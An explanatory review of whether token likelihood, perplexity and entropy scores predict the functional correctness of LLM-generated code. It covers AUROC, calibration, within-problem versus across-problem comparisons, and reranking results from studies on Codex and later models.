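# Do token likelihood and entropy predict whether generated code is correct, and does the signal weaken in stronger models?

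## What are likelihood and entropy, and how is their link to correct code measured?

Large language models write programs one token at a time, a token being a short piece of text such as a keyword, a bracket or part of a variable name. The model also computes a probability for each token it emits. Researchers combine these probabilities into one number per program, a token-probability score, and use it as an early guess at whether the program works. The score takes almost no extra computation because the model has already computed the probabilities. Running the program against tests gives much better evidence, but somebody has to write the tests, and Rathnasuriya and Yang (2026) point out in *Characterizing Overconfident Failure in LLM-Based Code Generation* that tests may be incomplete, expensive or unavailable.

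How well token probabilities predict whether code is correct depends on the model, the programming language and the method for combining the probabilities. It is an open question whether these predictions get worse as models get better at coding.

### From next-token probabilities to scores

A code model starts from a prompt, typically a function's name and arguments plus a description of what the function should do. The network outputs a number, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one by exponentiating each logit and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. A decoding rule then picks a token. Greedy decoding takes the most probable token, while sampling draws one at random according to the probabilities, often after a "temperature" setting has sharpened or flattened them. The chosen token is added to the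 text, and the network runs again on the longer text, repeating until the program ends.

Each step depends on everything before it, so the probability of a whole program $y = (y_1, \dots, y_T)$ given a prompt $x$ is a product:

$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

A product of several hundred numbers below one is tiny, so it is easier to work with logarithms. The negative log-likelihood (NLL) of a program is

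$$\mathrm{NLL}(y) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

With natural logarithms, NLL is measured in nats. A token with probability 1 adds nothing to the sum, one with probability 0.5 adds 0.69, and one with probability 0.01 adds 4.6, so a lower NLL means the text is more probable.

The summed NLL grows with length, so a long program nearly always looks worse than a short one. Dividing the sum by the number of tokens, $T$, gives the mean NLL per token. Two other common scores are computed from this mean. Length-normalised likelihood is $e^{-\text{mean NLL}}$, which equals the geometric mean of the token probabilities, and perplexity is its reciprocal, $e^{\text{mean NLL}}$. All three rank programs in the same order. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) tested both the sum and the mean in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, which introduced OpenAI's Codex model. They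 had Codex write many candidate programs per problem and then kept one. Keeping the candidate with the highest mean log-probability beat a random pick, while keeping the one with the highest summed log-probability could do slightly worse than random.

Entropy is a different kind of quantity. At position $t$ it is

$$H_t = -\sum_{v} p(v \mid x, y_{<t}) \log p(v \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where the sum runs over every token $v$ in the vocabulary. Likelihood depends only on the token that the model emitted. Entropy depends on the whole set of alternatives, and would be the same whichever of them the decoding rule had picked. It is zero when one token has all the probability and largest when every token is equally probable. The usual program-level score is the plain average of $H_t$ over all generated tokens; *When Uncertainty Isn't Enough* (2026), a study of self-correction in code generation, uses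 this version.

Suppose the emitted token has probability 0.40, so its NLL is 0.92 nats. The entropy is 0.67 nats if a single other token has the remaining 0.60, but 3.13 nats if sixty other tokens have 0.01 each. NLL can also be high when entropy is low. If sampling draws a token with probability 0.01 while another token has 0.99, the NLL is 4.6 nats and the entropy is 0.06 nats.

When tokens are sampled from the model's own distribution, the expected NLL of the next token equals the entropy of that distribution, so average NLL and average entropy tend to be close over a long program. They need not match on text that people wrote. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (2025) studies whether a model's entropy matches its log loss on real text.

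The last family, worst-token scores, uses only the least certain tokens in the program. The simplest is the lowest token probability, $\min_t p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$. Rathnasuriya and Yang instead average the lowest tenth of the token probabilities. *Code Is More Than Text* (2026) averages the $K$ largest token entropies, with $K = 5$, on the grounds that one wrong operator can break the program.

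*Code Is More Than Text* calls its score "Top-K token entropy", where $K$ is the number of positions in the program that it counts. *Functional Entropy* (Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) uses nearly the same words for a different score, in which $K$ is the number of alternative tokens considered at each position. It takes the $K$ most probable tokens, rescales their probabilities to sum to one, and computes the entropy over them. It then divides that entropy by $\log K$ and subtracts the result from one, so higher scores mean more certainty. Its worst-token version is the minimum of these scores over the program.

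The method used to combine token probabilities into a single score can matter a lot. Suppose program A has nine tokens with probability 0.99 and one with probability 0.40, while program B has ten tokens with probability 0.90.

| Score | Program A | Program B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the whole program | 0.365 | 0.349 |
| Mean NLL | 0.101 | 0.105 |
| Length-normalised likelihood | 0.904 | 0.900 |
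| Perplexity | 1.106 | 1.111 |
| Lowest token probability | 0.40 | 0.90 |

By mean NLL the programs are almost tied, with A a hair ahead. By lowest token probability B wins easily. Neither ranking is right in itself. The token at 0.40 could be a harmless choice between two variable names, or it could be the spot where the program went wrong, and an average hides it either way. (The table has no row for entropy, because the probabilities of the emitted tokens are not enough to compute it.)

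### What counts as a correct program

To test whether any of these scores is useful, researchers need to judge whether each program is correct. They usually use functional correctness, which means that the program passes all of a problem's official tests, which the model doesn't see. Chen and colleagues argued for this over the older practice of comparing a program's text with a reference solution, because very different programs can do the same job. Their benchmark, HumanEval, has 164 hand-written Python problems with an average of 7.7 tests each. A model's pass rate, or pass@1, is the share of problems it solves with one attempt each; the 12-billion-parameter Codex had a pass rate of 28.8%. When researchers draw $n$ programs for a problem and $c$ of them pass, $c/n$ estimates the chance that a single attempt succeeds.

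However, code can pass its tests and still be wrong. SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 real issues from Python projects. Its tests come from the projects' pull requests, and developers wrote them to check one particular fix. In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) built stronger tests and reran 11,041 patches that had passed the originals. The new tests rejected 2,184 of them (19.78%). One issue, from the web framework Django, involved sending a database password to another process through an environment variable, which must be a string. The original test tried only a password that was already a string, so 25 patches passed without converting it.

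In every study, some programs labeled "correct" are broken, and this affects the measurements. A share of one fifth is probably near the worst case. *Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026) cites a false-positive rate of 6.5% in a sample of 101 for LiveCodeBench, a set of programming-contest problems.

### Counting pairs

The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the usual measure of how well a score separates correct programs from incorrect ones. It is the probability that a randomly chosen correct program gets a better score than a randomly chosen incorrect one. Hanley and McNeil showed the equivalent result for medical diagnosis in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*: the area equals the probability that a randomly chosen diseased person gets a more suspicious rating than a randomly chosen healthy one.

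To calculate AUROC, each correct program's score is compared with each incorrect program's score. If three correct programs score 0.95, 0.90 and 0.70, and two incorrect ones score 0.85 and 0.60, there are six pairs. The correct program scores higher in every pair except 0.70 against 0.85, so the AUROC is five out of six, or about 0.83. A tie would count as half. An AUROC of 1 means that every correct program scores higher than every incorrect one, 0.5 is what random scores would give on average, and a value below 0.5 means that incorrect programs tend to score higher. Some studies treat failure as the thing to detect and reverse the score to match, which leaves the AUROC unchanged.

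AUROC does not inherently depend on the pass rate, so a model can solve nearly every problem and still have a score that is useless for predicting correctness. But a very high or very low pass rate leaves few incorrect or few correct programs to compare, which makes the AUROC estimate less reliable. Rathnasuriya and Yang left BigCodeBench out of their main AUROC comparison for this reason, since their four models' pass rates on that benchmark ranged from 6.5% to 23.8%.

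Weak tests distort AUROC too. Suppose a score has a true AUROC of 0.80, but a fifth of the programs that pass are broken and have scores like those of the other broken programs. When one of these mislabelled programs is paired with a failing program, it scores higher only half the time, so the measured AUROC is 0.8 × 0.80 + 0.2 × 0.50 = 0.74. If the mislabelled programs instead have especially high scores, the measured AUROC is too high, because ranking this broken code highly counts as a success.

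### Ranking well and being calibrated

AUROC uses only the order of the scores, while calibration depends on their values. If the scores are calibrated, about 80% of programs with a score near 0.8 pass, for example. Expected calibration error, a common measure of miscalibration, groups programs into bins by score and averages the gap between each bin's average score and its observed pass rate, weighted by the number of programs in the bin.

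A score can rank correct programs above incorrect ones without being calibrated, or the reverse. If three correct programs score 0.99, 0.98 and 0.97, and two incorrect ones score 0.96 and 0.95, the AUROC is 1. But the scores are badly calibrated as probabilities of success, because they average 0.97 and only 60% of the programs work. If all five programs scored 0.60 instead, calibration would be perfect, but the AUROC would be 0.5 because every pair would be tied.

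*Know When You're Wrong* (Xie, Liu and Yao, 2026) tested Qwen3-4B on seven tasks outside coding. It took confidence scores from the probabilities the model assigned to its answers or to its own yes-or-no verdicts on them. The average AUROC was good, at 0.806, but the calibration error was 0.163, meaning that confidence and accuracy differed by about 16 percentage points on average.

Rathnasuriya and Yang found the opposite case in code. CodeLlama, the model they tested, solved 46.0% of MBPP+, a set of 378 introductory Python problems. Its average token probability was 0.925 in passing programs and 0.919 in failing ones, so treating these probabilities as chances of success would greatly overestimate how often its programs pass. They then used Platt scaling, a standard method that fits a curve to convert the score into a pass probability. The Brier score, which is the mean squared error of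 the predicted probabilities, fell from 0.459 to 0.248. Predicting 46% for every program would also give 0.248 (0.46 × 0.54). Platt scaling fixed the calibration, but the score still had almost no ability to tell one program from another. Its Brier skill score, the gain over that constant prediction, was about 0.001.

Length-normalised likelihood is a typical probability per token. It lies between 0 and 1, so it can be mistaken for a probability of success, but a value of 0.95 need not mean that the code has a 95% chance of passing.

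### Across problems and within one problem

Researchers use the AUROC for two different comparisons. In an across-problem comparison, the model writes one program for each of many problems, and researchers check whether the programs that pass have better scores than those that fail. This applies when a tool has a single answer and must either show or withhold it. In a same-problem comparison, the model writes several programs for one problem, and researchers check whether the ones that work have better scores. This applies when a tool has ten candidates and can return only one. Zenn and Geiping (2026), in *When are likely answers right?*, use the terms "within-dataset" and "within-sample" correlation for roughly the same distinction.

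*Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of how AUROC pooled across questions can differ from AUROC within each question. A model answers two questions ten times each. On the first question, nine answers are right, and all ten have a score of 1. On the second, one answer is right, and all ten have a score of 0. The AUROC is 0.9 across all twenty answers, but 0.5 within either question because all the scores there are equal. The score distinguishes the easy question from the hard one but gives no information about which answers to a given question are right.

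A perfectly calibrated score can still be useless for choosing between two answers to the same question. *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs* (Taubenfeld, Sheffer and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical model that gets easy questions right 95% of the time and hard ones 5% of the time. If every answer to an easy question scores 0.95 and every answer to a hard one scores 0.05, the score is perfectly calibrated, but right and wrong answers to the same question get the same score.

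A score can also separate correct from incorrect programs within each problem but not reliably across problems. Suppose the correct program for each problem scores 0.01 higher than the incorrect one, but some problems require unusual library names, which lower the scores of all their programs by 0.15. Within each problem, the AUROC is 1. Pooling the programs from many such problems lowers the AUROC towards 0.5, because the differences between problems are much larger than the 0.01 gap.

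The first of these two patterns seems to be the more common. Zhou and colleagues tested five models on maths and science questions with four token-level scores. In all twenty combinations, the score was better at identifying which questions a model tends to get right than at picking out the right answers to a single question. The study didn't test code, so it doesn't show whether the same is true of programs, but it is reason enough to treat the two kinds of result separately. Same-problem comparisons also cover fewer problems. If all the candidates pass, or all fail, there are no pairs of correct and incorrect answers to compare, so the result describes only problems that the model solves some of the time.

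### Why expect a link at all

The way language models are trained gives a reason to expect a link between likelihood and correctness. They first learn to predict the next token of existing text by minimizing the NLL of that text. Up to a constant, this is the same as minimizing the distance between the model's distribution and that of the training data, as Xie and colleagues explain. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) cites strong evidence that models with only this first stage of training are calibrated on next tokens, meaning that when they give a token a probability of 80%, it comes next about 80% of the time. If most of the training data is correct, correct continuations should get more probability than incorrect ones. Zenn and Geiping call this expectation natural but too simple, because researchers have known for years that searching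 harder for the most probable output often makes the output worse.

One problem with using likelihood to predict correctness is that next-token training rewards predicting what a programmer would type, whereas tests check what the finished program does. Rathnasuriya and Yang show two CodeLlama programs for the same task, which involves comparing the elements of a list with one another. One compares all pairs and passes, while the other compares only neighbours and fails. Both look like ordinary code and have similar mean token probabilities.

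Likelihood can also mislead because the same answer can be written in many ways. Nakkiran and colleagues give the example of a question about the capital of France, where "Paris", "It's Paris" and a full sentence are all the same answer, so the probability of any one wording is a poor guide to the model's confidence in the answer. The problem is severe for programs, because renaming a variable or reordering two lines can change the text without changing what the program does. If a model writes a correct algorithm 60% of the time, in six equally probable versions, and a faulty one 40% of the time, always in the same words, then each correct version has a probability of only 10% and the most probable program is the faulty one.

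*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) proves a link between how often a model generates errors and how well its probabilities separate valid text from errors, but the result does not directly apply to coding benchmarks. The paper turns a language model into a classifier that accepts a text as valid if its probability exceeds a fixed threshold. It proves that the share of errors in what the model generates is at least about twice this classifier's error rate, minus two correction terms that are often small. When those terms are small, a model that seldom generates errors must also be good at telling valid text from invalid text by probability alone. However, the classifier is tested on a set that is half valid text and half errors drawn uniformly at random from all plausible ones, most of which a good model would hardly ever write. The failing programs in a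 coding benchmark are errors that the model did write, because it gave their tokens high probability.

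## How well do the scores separate working from failing programs across different problems?

In studies published in 2026, scores based on average token probability rank a working program above a failing one 55% to 70% of the time, depending on the benchmark and averaged over models. Chance would give 50%. The idea that improbable code is suspect is older than large language models, and early results also showed a real difference between working and failing code, with a lot of overlap.

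### Predictable code and suspicious lines

Hindle, Barr and colleagues (2012), in *On the Naturalness of Software*, used n-gram models to measure how repetitive code is. These models estimate a token's probability by counting how often it followed the preceding few tokens in a training text. The researchers trained each model on 90% of a body of text and computed the mean NLL, which they call cross-entropy and measure in bits (one bit is 0.69 nats), on the other 10%. For English, the mean fell from about 10 bits per token with no context to just under 8 bits with long contexts. Ten Java projects scored far lower, under 2 bits in some cases. A mean of 2 bits is a perplexity of 4, equivalent to choosing among 4 equally probable tokens, and 8 bits is equivalent to choosing among 256.

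Java's much stricter grammar might have explained the whole difference from English. To check, Hindle and colleagues trained a model on one project and tested it on the other nine. The mean NLL was always lower when the training and test text came from the same project, so much of the regularity came from names and coding habits specific to each project.

Ray, Hellendoorn and colleagues tested whether unpredictable code is more likely to be wrong in *On the "Naturalness" of Buggy Code* (2015). They collected 8,296 bug fixes from the histories of ten open-source Java projects, treated the lines that each fix deleted as buggy, and compared them with lines that no fix had touched. Their model combined n-gram counts from the file containing the line with counts from the rest of the project. Buggy lines had a mean NLL about 0.8 bits higher than other lines.

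With 88,058 buggy lines and more than 58 million unchanged ones, chance could not explain the difference. But the averages were only about a quarter of a standard deviation apart (an effect size of 0.26). If the scores in both groups follow bell curves of equal width, this corresponds to an AUROC of 0.57. For small fixes, which deleted at most two lines, the effect size was 0.56, or an AUROC of about 0.65. Ray and colleagues suggest that larger fixes also delete ordinary lines that were only indirectly involved in the bug.

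The method works in one of their examples and fails in another. In the networking project Netty, a programmer called the method `setSuccess` instead of `trySuccess`, which the same file used three times. The wrong line scored 5.96 bits and the corrected one 1.34. In the other case, a programmer copied a line containing `maxChunkSize` and forgot to change that name. Because the copied line repeated existing code, it had a low score, and fixing the bug raised the score by 5.75 bits.

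Correct lines can score badly too, especially declarations that introduce new names. Ray and colleagues ranked lines by raw score and measured how many bugs were found per line inspected. When they inspected the top 5% of lines, the ranking was only 17% better than a random order. It became more than twice as good as random once they compared each line with others of its syntactic type and gave more weight to types with a history of bugs.

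*Code for Machines, Not Just Humans* (2026) links these two papers to work by Sharma and colleagues, who found that higher entropy goes with lower functional correctness in model-generated code. The newer task is probably harder in one respect. Ray and colleagues scored code that people had written, whereas here a language model scores its own output. The model would tend to avoid improbable slips like `setSuccess` when writing the code, so more of the remaining mistakes should look like `maxChunkSize`, which is ordinary text in the wrong place.

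### Three studies of generated programs

Bouchard and colleagues tested five closed models: OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, Flash and Flash-Lite. Each model wrote one program per problem by greedy decoding. The problems were 1,055 Python tasks from LiveCodeBench, 386 Java tasks from MultiPL-E, and 270 SQL database queries from LiveSQLBench. A SQL query counted as correct if its output matched that of a reference query.

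Rathnasuriya and Yang used four open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters: CodeLlama, DeepSeek-Coder, OpenCoder and Qwen2.5-Coder. Their main comparison covers MBPP+ and HumanEval+, which is HumanEval with stronger tests. They computed 17 scores for each program, but only seven come from that program's token probabilities alone. The other ten come from comparing several generated programs or prompting a language model to judge the program.

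*Code Is More Than Text* covers five open models, all from more recent families than CodeLlama: Qwen3-14B, Qwen3-32B, Qwen3-Coder-30B, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite and Devstral-Small. The models generated Python programs by greedy decoding for HumanEval, 500 MBPP problems and two sets of 1,000 problems from APPS, a collection of programming-contest and practice problems. The two APPS sets are "Introductory" and "Interview", which is harder.

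The table gives the AUROC of the simplest likelihood score in each study: length-normalised likelihood for Bouchard and colleagues, perplexity for Rathnasuriya and Yang, and mean token probability for *Code Is More Than Text*. The last column is an unweighted average over the models.

| Study | Benchmark | Lowest and highest model | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bouchard and colleagues | LiveCodeBench (Python) | 0.580–0.761 | 0.704 |
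| | MultiPL-E (Java) | 0.551–0.638 | 0.597 |
| | LiveSQLBench (SQL) | 0.529–0.678 | 0.613 |
| Rathnasuriya and Yang | HumanEval+ | 0.617–0.670 | 0.635 |
| | MBPP+ | 0.517–0.622 | 0.567 |
| *Code Is More Than Text* | APPS Introductory | 0.469–0.716 | 0.562 |
| | APPS Interview | 0.519–0.619 | 0.558 |
| | HumanEval | 0.393–0.675 | 0.576 |
| | MBPP | 0.510–0.596 | 0.547 |

Nearly all the values are above 0.5, so likelihood is linked to correctness in most settings, but the link is weak. Only LiveCodeBench has an average above 0.65, and even there one model's value is only 0.580.

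Using entropy instead of likelihood makes almost no difference on average. Across all the models and benchmarks in the table, the mean AUROC is 0.639 for average entropy and 0.638 for likelihood in Bouchard and colleagues' study, 0.601 for both in Rathnasuriya and Yang's, and 0.563 and 0.561 in *Code Is More Than Text*. (Bouchard and colleagues compute entropy over only the most probable tokens.) For a particular model and benchmark, the two AUROCs can differ by as much as 0.11. Averaging entropy over only the five highest-entropy tokens gives a higher AUROC in *Code Is More Than Text*, 0.655.

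More elaborate scores also did poorly at separating working from failing programs in Rathnasuriya and Yang's experiments. For each of the eight pairs of model and benchmark, they report the best result among the 17 scores, and these results range from 0.598 to 0.696. No score was best for every pair. For example, perplexity was best for CodeLlama on HumanEval+, while a measure of disagreement among several samples was best for three of the four models on MBPP+. These figures somewhat overstate how well the scores would work in practice, because a user would have to choose a score before knowing which would perform best.

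### Does the programming language matter?

Bouchard and colleagues found the highest AUROCs on Python and suggest this is because models have seen more Python in training and Python solutions vary more. They describe SQL as the hardest case for token-probability scores, possibly because its constrained syntax leads to high token probabilities whether or not the query is right. The lowest AUROC for likelihood, 0.529, is on SQL, but with 270 problems its standard error is about 0.035, so it is consistent with both chance and an AUROC near 0.6. The average over the five models is slightly lower on Java than on SQL, but the difference is too small to mean much.

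This study also uses a different set of problems for each language, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of the language from that of the problems. The Java problems are translations of MBPP, which has the lowest average in both of the other studies even in Python. The weak result for Java may therefore be due more to MBPP than to Java.

*Code Is More Than Text* comes closer to isolating the effect of programming language by also testing Qwen3-Coder-30B on HumanEval-X, which translates the HumanEval problems into other languages. The AUROC for mean entropy was highest in Java at 0.624, followed by 0.582 in JavaScript, 0.543 in C++ and 0.510 in Go, compared with 0.581 for the same model on the original Python version. However, the model failed only about nine of the 164 Python problems, so the standard error of an AUROC near 0.58 is about 0.09 by Hanley and McNeil's formula. If the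 model fails about as rarely in the other languages, chance alone could produce this ordering, and establishing a language effect would require many more failures.

### A significant gap that hardly sorts anything

Rathnasuriya and Yang also report the average token probability, which they call confidence, separately for passing and failing programs. The p-value in the next table is the probability of a gap at least as large as the one observed if the two groups had the same true average. The AUROC is for perplexity, as before.

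| Benchmark | Model | Passing | Failing | p-value | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval+ | CodeLlama | 0.962 | 0.956 | 0.002 | 0.670 |
| | DeepSeek-Coder | 0.951 | 0.943 | 0.028 | 0.623 |
| | OpenCoder | 0.956 | 0.948 | 0.057 | 0.630 |
| | Qwen2.5-Coder | 0.947 | 0.935 | 0.045 | 0.617 |
| MBPP+ | CodeLlama | 0.925 | 0.919 | 0.021 | 0.568 |
| | DeepSeek-Coder | 0.944 | 0.938 | 0.022 | 0.561 |
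| | OpenCoder | 0.924 | 0.922 | 0.607 | 0.517 |
| | Qwen2.5-Coder | 0.901 | 0.881 | below 0.001 | 0.622 |

Passing programs have the higher average in all eight rows, and in six of them the gap is significant at the usual 5% level. But the gaps are tiny, around 0.01. (On BigCodeBench, two of the four models were more confident in their failing programs.)

The same gap in scores separates passing from failing programs less well when scores vary more within each group. CodeLlama's gap is 0.006 on both HumanEval+ and MBPP+. On HumanEval+, the standard deviations are 0.012 for passing programs and 0.014 for failing ones, and the AUROC is 0.670. On MBPP+, the standard deviations are about twice as large, so the two groups overlap more and the AUROC is 0.568.

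Statistical significance depends on the number of programs as well. DeepSeek-Coder's results on MBPP+ include 250 passing programs, with a mean of 0.944 and a standard deviation of 0.023, and 128 failing ones, with a mean of 0.938 and a standard deviation of 0.026. The standard error of the difference between the means is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.023^2}{250} + \frac{0.026^2}{128}} \approx 0.0027$$

The gap of 0.006 is more than twice this, hence the p-value of 0.022. The AUROC has no such division by the number of programs. If both groups follow bell curves, and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution,

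$$\text{AUROC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{0.944 - 0.938}{\sqrt{0.023^2 + 0.026^2}}\right) \approx 0.57$$

This AUROC of about 0.57 is close to the 0.561 that Rathnasuriya and Yang measured for perplexity. Testing a hundred times as many programs would make the standard error ten times smaller and the p-value tiny, but the AUROC would stay about the same.

Suppose a tool accepted only DeepSeek-Coder's programs with confidence above 0.941, halfway between the two means. On the same bell-curve assumption, it would accept about 138 of the 250 working programs and 58 of the 128 broken ones. Of the accepted programs, 70% would work, compared with 66% with no filter, but the tool would reject 112 working programs.

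A result can have a larger p-value and still show better separation. OpenCoder's gap on HumanEval+ just misses significance (p = 0.057), but its AUROC of 0.630 is well above DeepSeek-Coder's 0.561 on MBPP+, where the gap is significant. HumanEval+ has fewer than half as many problems as MBPP+, so the same degree of separation produces a larger p-value.

### Correlation within a benchmark

Zenn and Geiping studied the same link with a different statistic and a wider range of settings. They tested 14 models from the Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and Olmo 3 families, using eight decoding methods and six benchmarks, of which only HumanEval involves code. Some were base models, trained only to predict the next token, and others were post-trained. For each combination of model, decoding method and benchmark, they checked whether answers with a higher log-probability were more often correct.

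The correlations were usually positive. In Zenn and Geiping's detailed example, the base version of Qwen3-8B, the correlation was close to perfect on MATH500, a set of competition maths problems, and smaller but positive on HumanEval. It was also positive on three question-answering benchmarks and negative only on IFEval, which tests whether a model obeys formatting instructions. Across all the models, the correlations depended mostly on the benchmark and the kind of model, and hardly at all on the decoding method. They were mostly positive for post-trained models and more mixed for base models.

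These correlations can look much stronger than the AUROCs above, partly because of how Zenn and Geiping calculate them. They sort the answers by log-probability, divide them into ten equal-sized bins, and average the log-probability and the correctness within each bin. Then they compute Pearson's correlation coefficient, $r$, from the ten pairs of averages. The averaging removes most of the variation between individual answers, so $r$ can show whether the pass rate tends to rise with log-probability, but not how well log-probability separates correct answers from incorrect ones.

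For example, suppose the pass rate rises by two percentage points per bin, from 41% in the lowest of ten bins to 59% in the highest. If the bins' average log-probabilities are evenly spaced, the ten points lie on a straight line and $r$ is exactly 1. But 41% of the programs in the highest bin still fail. Ranking programs by bin, with programs in the same bin tied, gives an AUROC of only 0.57. The correlation between bin number and correctness for individual programs is about 0.11.

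Zenn and Geiping checked their results with Spearman's rank correlation, computed from individual answers. The overall pattern was the same, but they note that the binned values "seem to be more extreme". Because each answer is either correct or incorrect, Spearman's coefficient can't reach 1 even if every correct answer outranks every incorrect one. At a pass rate of 50%, an AUROC of 0.60 corresponds to a Spearman correlation of about 0.17, so one would expect a small positive coefficient given the three studies of generated programs.

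Length may also complicate the comparison, because Zenn and Geiping's main results use the summed log-probability, which tends to be lower for longer programs. When they used the average per token instead, the Spearman correlations within a benchmark hardly changed.

The paper lists 500 HumanEval prompts, but the benchmark has only 164 problems, so the analysis may count some problems more than once. If so, the HumanEval correlation is less certain than it would be with 500 separate problems. Its direction still agrees with most of the AUROCs for HumanEval and HumanEval+.

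### Is the score mostly detecting hard problems?

A score can separate passing from failing programs across a benchmark just by distinguishing easy problems from hard ones, without detecting any mistakes.

The best evidence that this happens comes from scores that Rathnasuriya and Yang computed before the model had written any code. One of them is the mean NLL of the prompt. It can't reflect a mistake in the program, because the program doesn't exist yet. On MBPP+ it nevertheless predicted failure better than the finished program's perplexity did for three of the four models:

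| Model (MBPP+) | AUROC, mean NLL of the prompt | AUROC, perplexity of the program |
|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama | 0.590 | 0.568 |
| DeepSeek-Coder | 0.600 | 0.561 |
| OpenCoder | 0.570 | 0.517 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 0.550 | 0.622 |

For CodeLlama on HumanEval+, the entropy of the first token after the prompt had an AUROC of 0.700, higher than that of any of the 17 scores Rathnasuriya and Yang computed during or after generation.

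On HumanEval+, however, the program's perplexity beat the prompt's mean NLL for all four models, with an average AUROC of 0.635 against 0.555. So the program's token probabilities contain information that the prompt's mean NLL misses. This might be information about mistakes, or better information about difficulty, since a model's probabilities while it writes a solution could reveal more about how hard the problem is than its probabilities for the problem statement.

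Zenn and Geiping's results for repeated answers to the same prompt also suggest that log-probability reflects problem difficulty. For these answers, the correlations between log-probability and correctness centre on zero on most of their benchmarks, although the correlations across prompts are mostly positive. If log-probability reliably indicated mistakes, it should also help distinguish right from wrong answers to the same prompt.

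The spread of difficulty within each benchmark might also explain some of the variation between benchmarks. Suppose half the problems in a benchmark are easy, with a 90% pass rate, and half are hard, with a 30% pass rate. A score that only separates easy problems from hard ones has an AUROC of 0.81. If the pass rates are 65% and 55% instead, the overall pass rate is still 60%, but the AUROC falls to 0.55. LiveCodeBench, which has the highest average of any benchmark here, contains problems of widely varying difficulty, while MBPP consists of short introductory ones. The spread of difficulty could also explain the low values on the two APPS sets, since each contains problems from a single difficulty category. This is a guess, because the studies used different models and none of these comparisons varies the spread of difficulty alone.

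The scores may also reflect more than difficulty. A prompt can have a high NLL because its wording is unusual or its specification is vague, and Rathnasuriya and Yang mention that scores taken before generation may capture ambiguity and missing detail. A model may be more certain and more accurate on problems that resemble its training data, whether or not a person finds them easy.

A more direct test would measure difficulty separately, for instance by the share of other models that solve each problem, and compare scores only among problems of similar difficulty. If the AUROC fell to 0.5, difficulty would account for the whole signal. Comparing programs written for the same problem is stricter still, because they share the same prompt and difficulty.

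## Can likelihood pick the correct program among several written for the same problem?

Likelihood can sometimes help pick the correct program, but the gains are usually small. In several experiments, picking the candidate with the highest mean log-probability solved more problems than picking at random, though far fewer than selecting by running the tests. In others, it did no better than picking at random.

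Choosing among programs written for the same problem is harder than comparing programs across problems, because the candidates share a prompt and differences in problem difficulty can't help tell them apart. Those differences can be large even within one benchmark. On HumanEval, Chen and colleagues' largest Codex model had a 90% chance of passing a problem about adding one to every number in a list, a 17% chance on one about summing the odd numbers in even positions, and a 0.5% chance on one about unscrambling groups of three characters.

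### Choosing among Codex's programs

Chen and colleagues ran the first of these experiments on Codex-S, a version of Codex further trained on correct standalone functions. They sampled 100 programs from it for each HumanEval problem at a temperature of 0.8.

| Method | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| One random program at temperature 0.8 | 32.2% |
| Highest mean log-probability of 100 | 44.5% |
| Choosing with the tests | 77.5% |

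Choosing among the candidates by likelihood yielded a correct program about 12 percentage points more often than choosing at random, which is 27% of the gain from a perfect choice. Averaged over candidate sets of 1 to 100 programs, the gain was 11.6 points.

Some of this gain doesn't require choosing among programs. Codex-S solved 37.7% of the problems with a single program, apparently generated at temperature zero. A high temperature makes the candidates more varied, but it also causes more errors, because the model sometimes samples an improbable token that ruins the program. Picking by likelihood removes many of these programs. Generating 100 programs and keeping the most likely one solved only about 7 percentage points more of the problems than the single program did.

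Jain, Deoras and colleagues (2023) repeated the comparison with five models in *Lightweight reranking for language model generations*. They generated 125 programs per problem, repeatedly drew sets of 25, and checked whether the top-ranked program in each set passed. Each cell gives the percentage of problems solved by a random pick, then by the program with the highest mean log-probability. MBPP-S is a cleaned-up version of MBPP.

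| Model | HumanEval | MBPP-S | MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex-002 | 43.5 → 53.9 | 55.0 → 57.0 | 53.6 → 51.2 |
| Codex-001 | 34.5 → 40.8 | 49.4 → 51.5 | 47.5 → 50.3 |
| Codex-Cushman | 31.1 → 35.5 | 43.6 → 45.6 | 30.5 → 31.9 |
| Llama-30B | 20.7 → 22.8 | 32.5 → 34.8 | 26.2 → 27.3 |
| Llama-13B | 14.2 → 17.0 | 24.7 → 27.0 | 18.5 → 19.7 |

Choosing by likelihood beat choosing at random in 14 of the 15 cases. The average gain was 5.2 points on HumanEval, 2.1 on MBPP-S and 0.8 on MBPP. Likelihood did worse than random only for Codex-002 on MBPP, although that model had the largest gain on HumanEval.

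Jain and colleagues also tried a score that uses no probabilities. It counts how many different tokens a program shares with the other candidates, so it favours programs that resemble the rest. Choosing among Codex-002's programs by this score solved 53.9% of HumanEval problems, the same as choosing by likelihood, and 58.0% of MBPP problems, compared with 51.2% for likelihood. Likelihood may help mainly by favouring typical programs, which can also be found by comparing the texts. Combining the probabilities with token overlap raised the results to 56.8% on HumanEval and 59.4% on MBPP, so the probabilities did add some information.

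### Correlations centred on zero

Zenn and Geiping found mostly positive correlations between log-probability and correctness across different prompts. They also tested repeated answers to the same prompt, sampling 32 per prompt at a low temperature (0.25) and computing a separate rank correlation for each prompt. On five of their six benchmarks, including HumanEval, these correlations were spread symmetrically around zero. Only the maths benchmark, MATH500, had a positive average.

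The spread in the correlations means little, because correlations computed from 32 answers would have a standard deviation of about 0.18 even if log-probability had no link to correctness. The average over many prompts is more informative, and it was close to zero.

Two differences in method could explain part of the apparent contradiction with the Codex results. First, Zenn and Geiping used the summed log-probability, which did worse than the mean in Chen and colleagues' test. They repeated several of their other analyses with the mean per token, but not this one. Second, the temperatures differed. At 0.25 the model seldom draws an improbable token, so there are fewer sampling errors that likelihood could detect.

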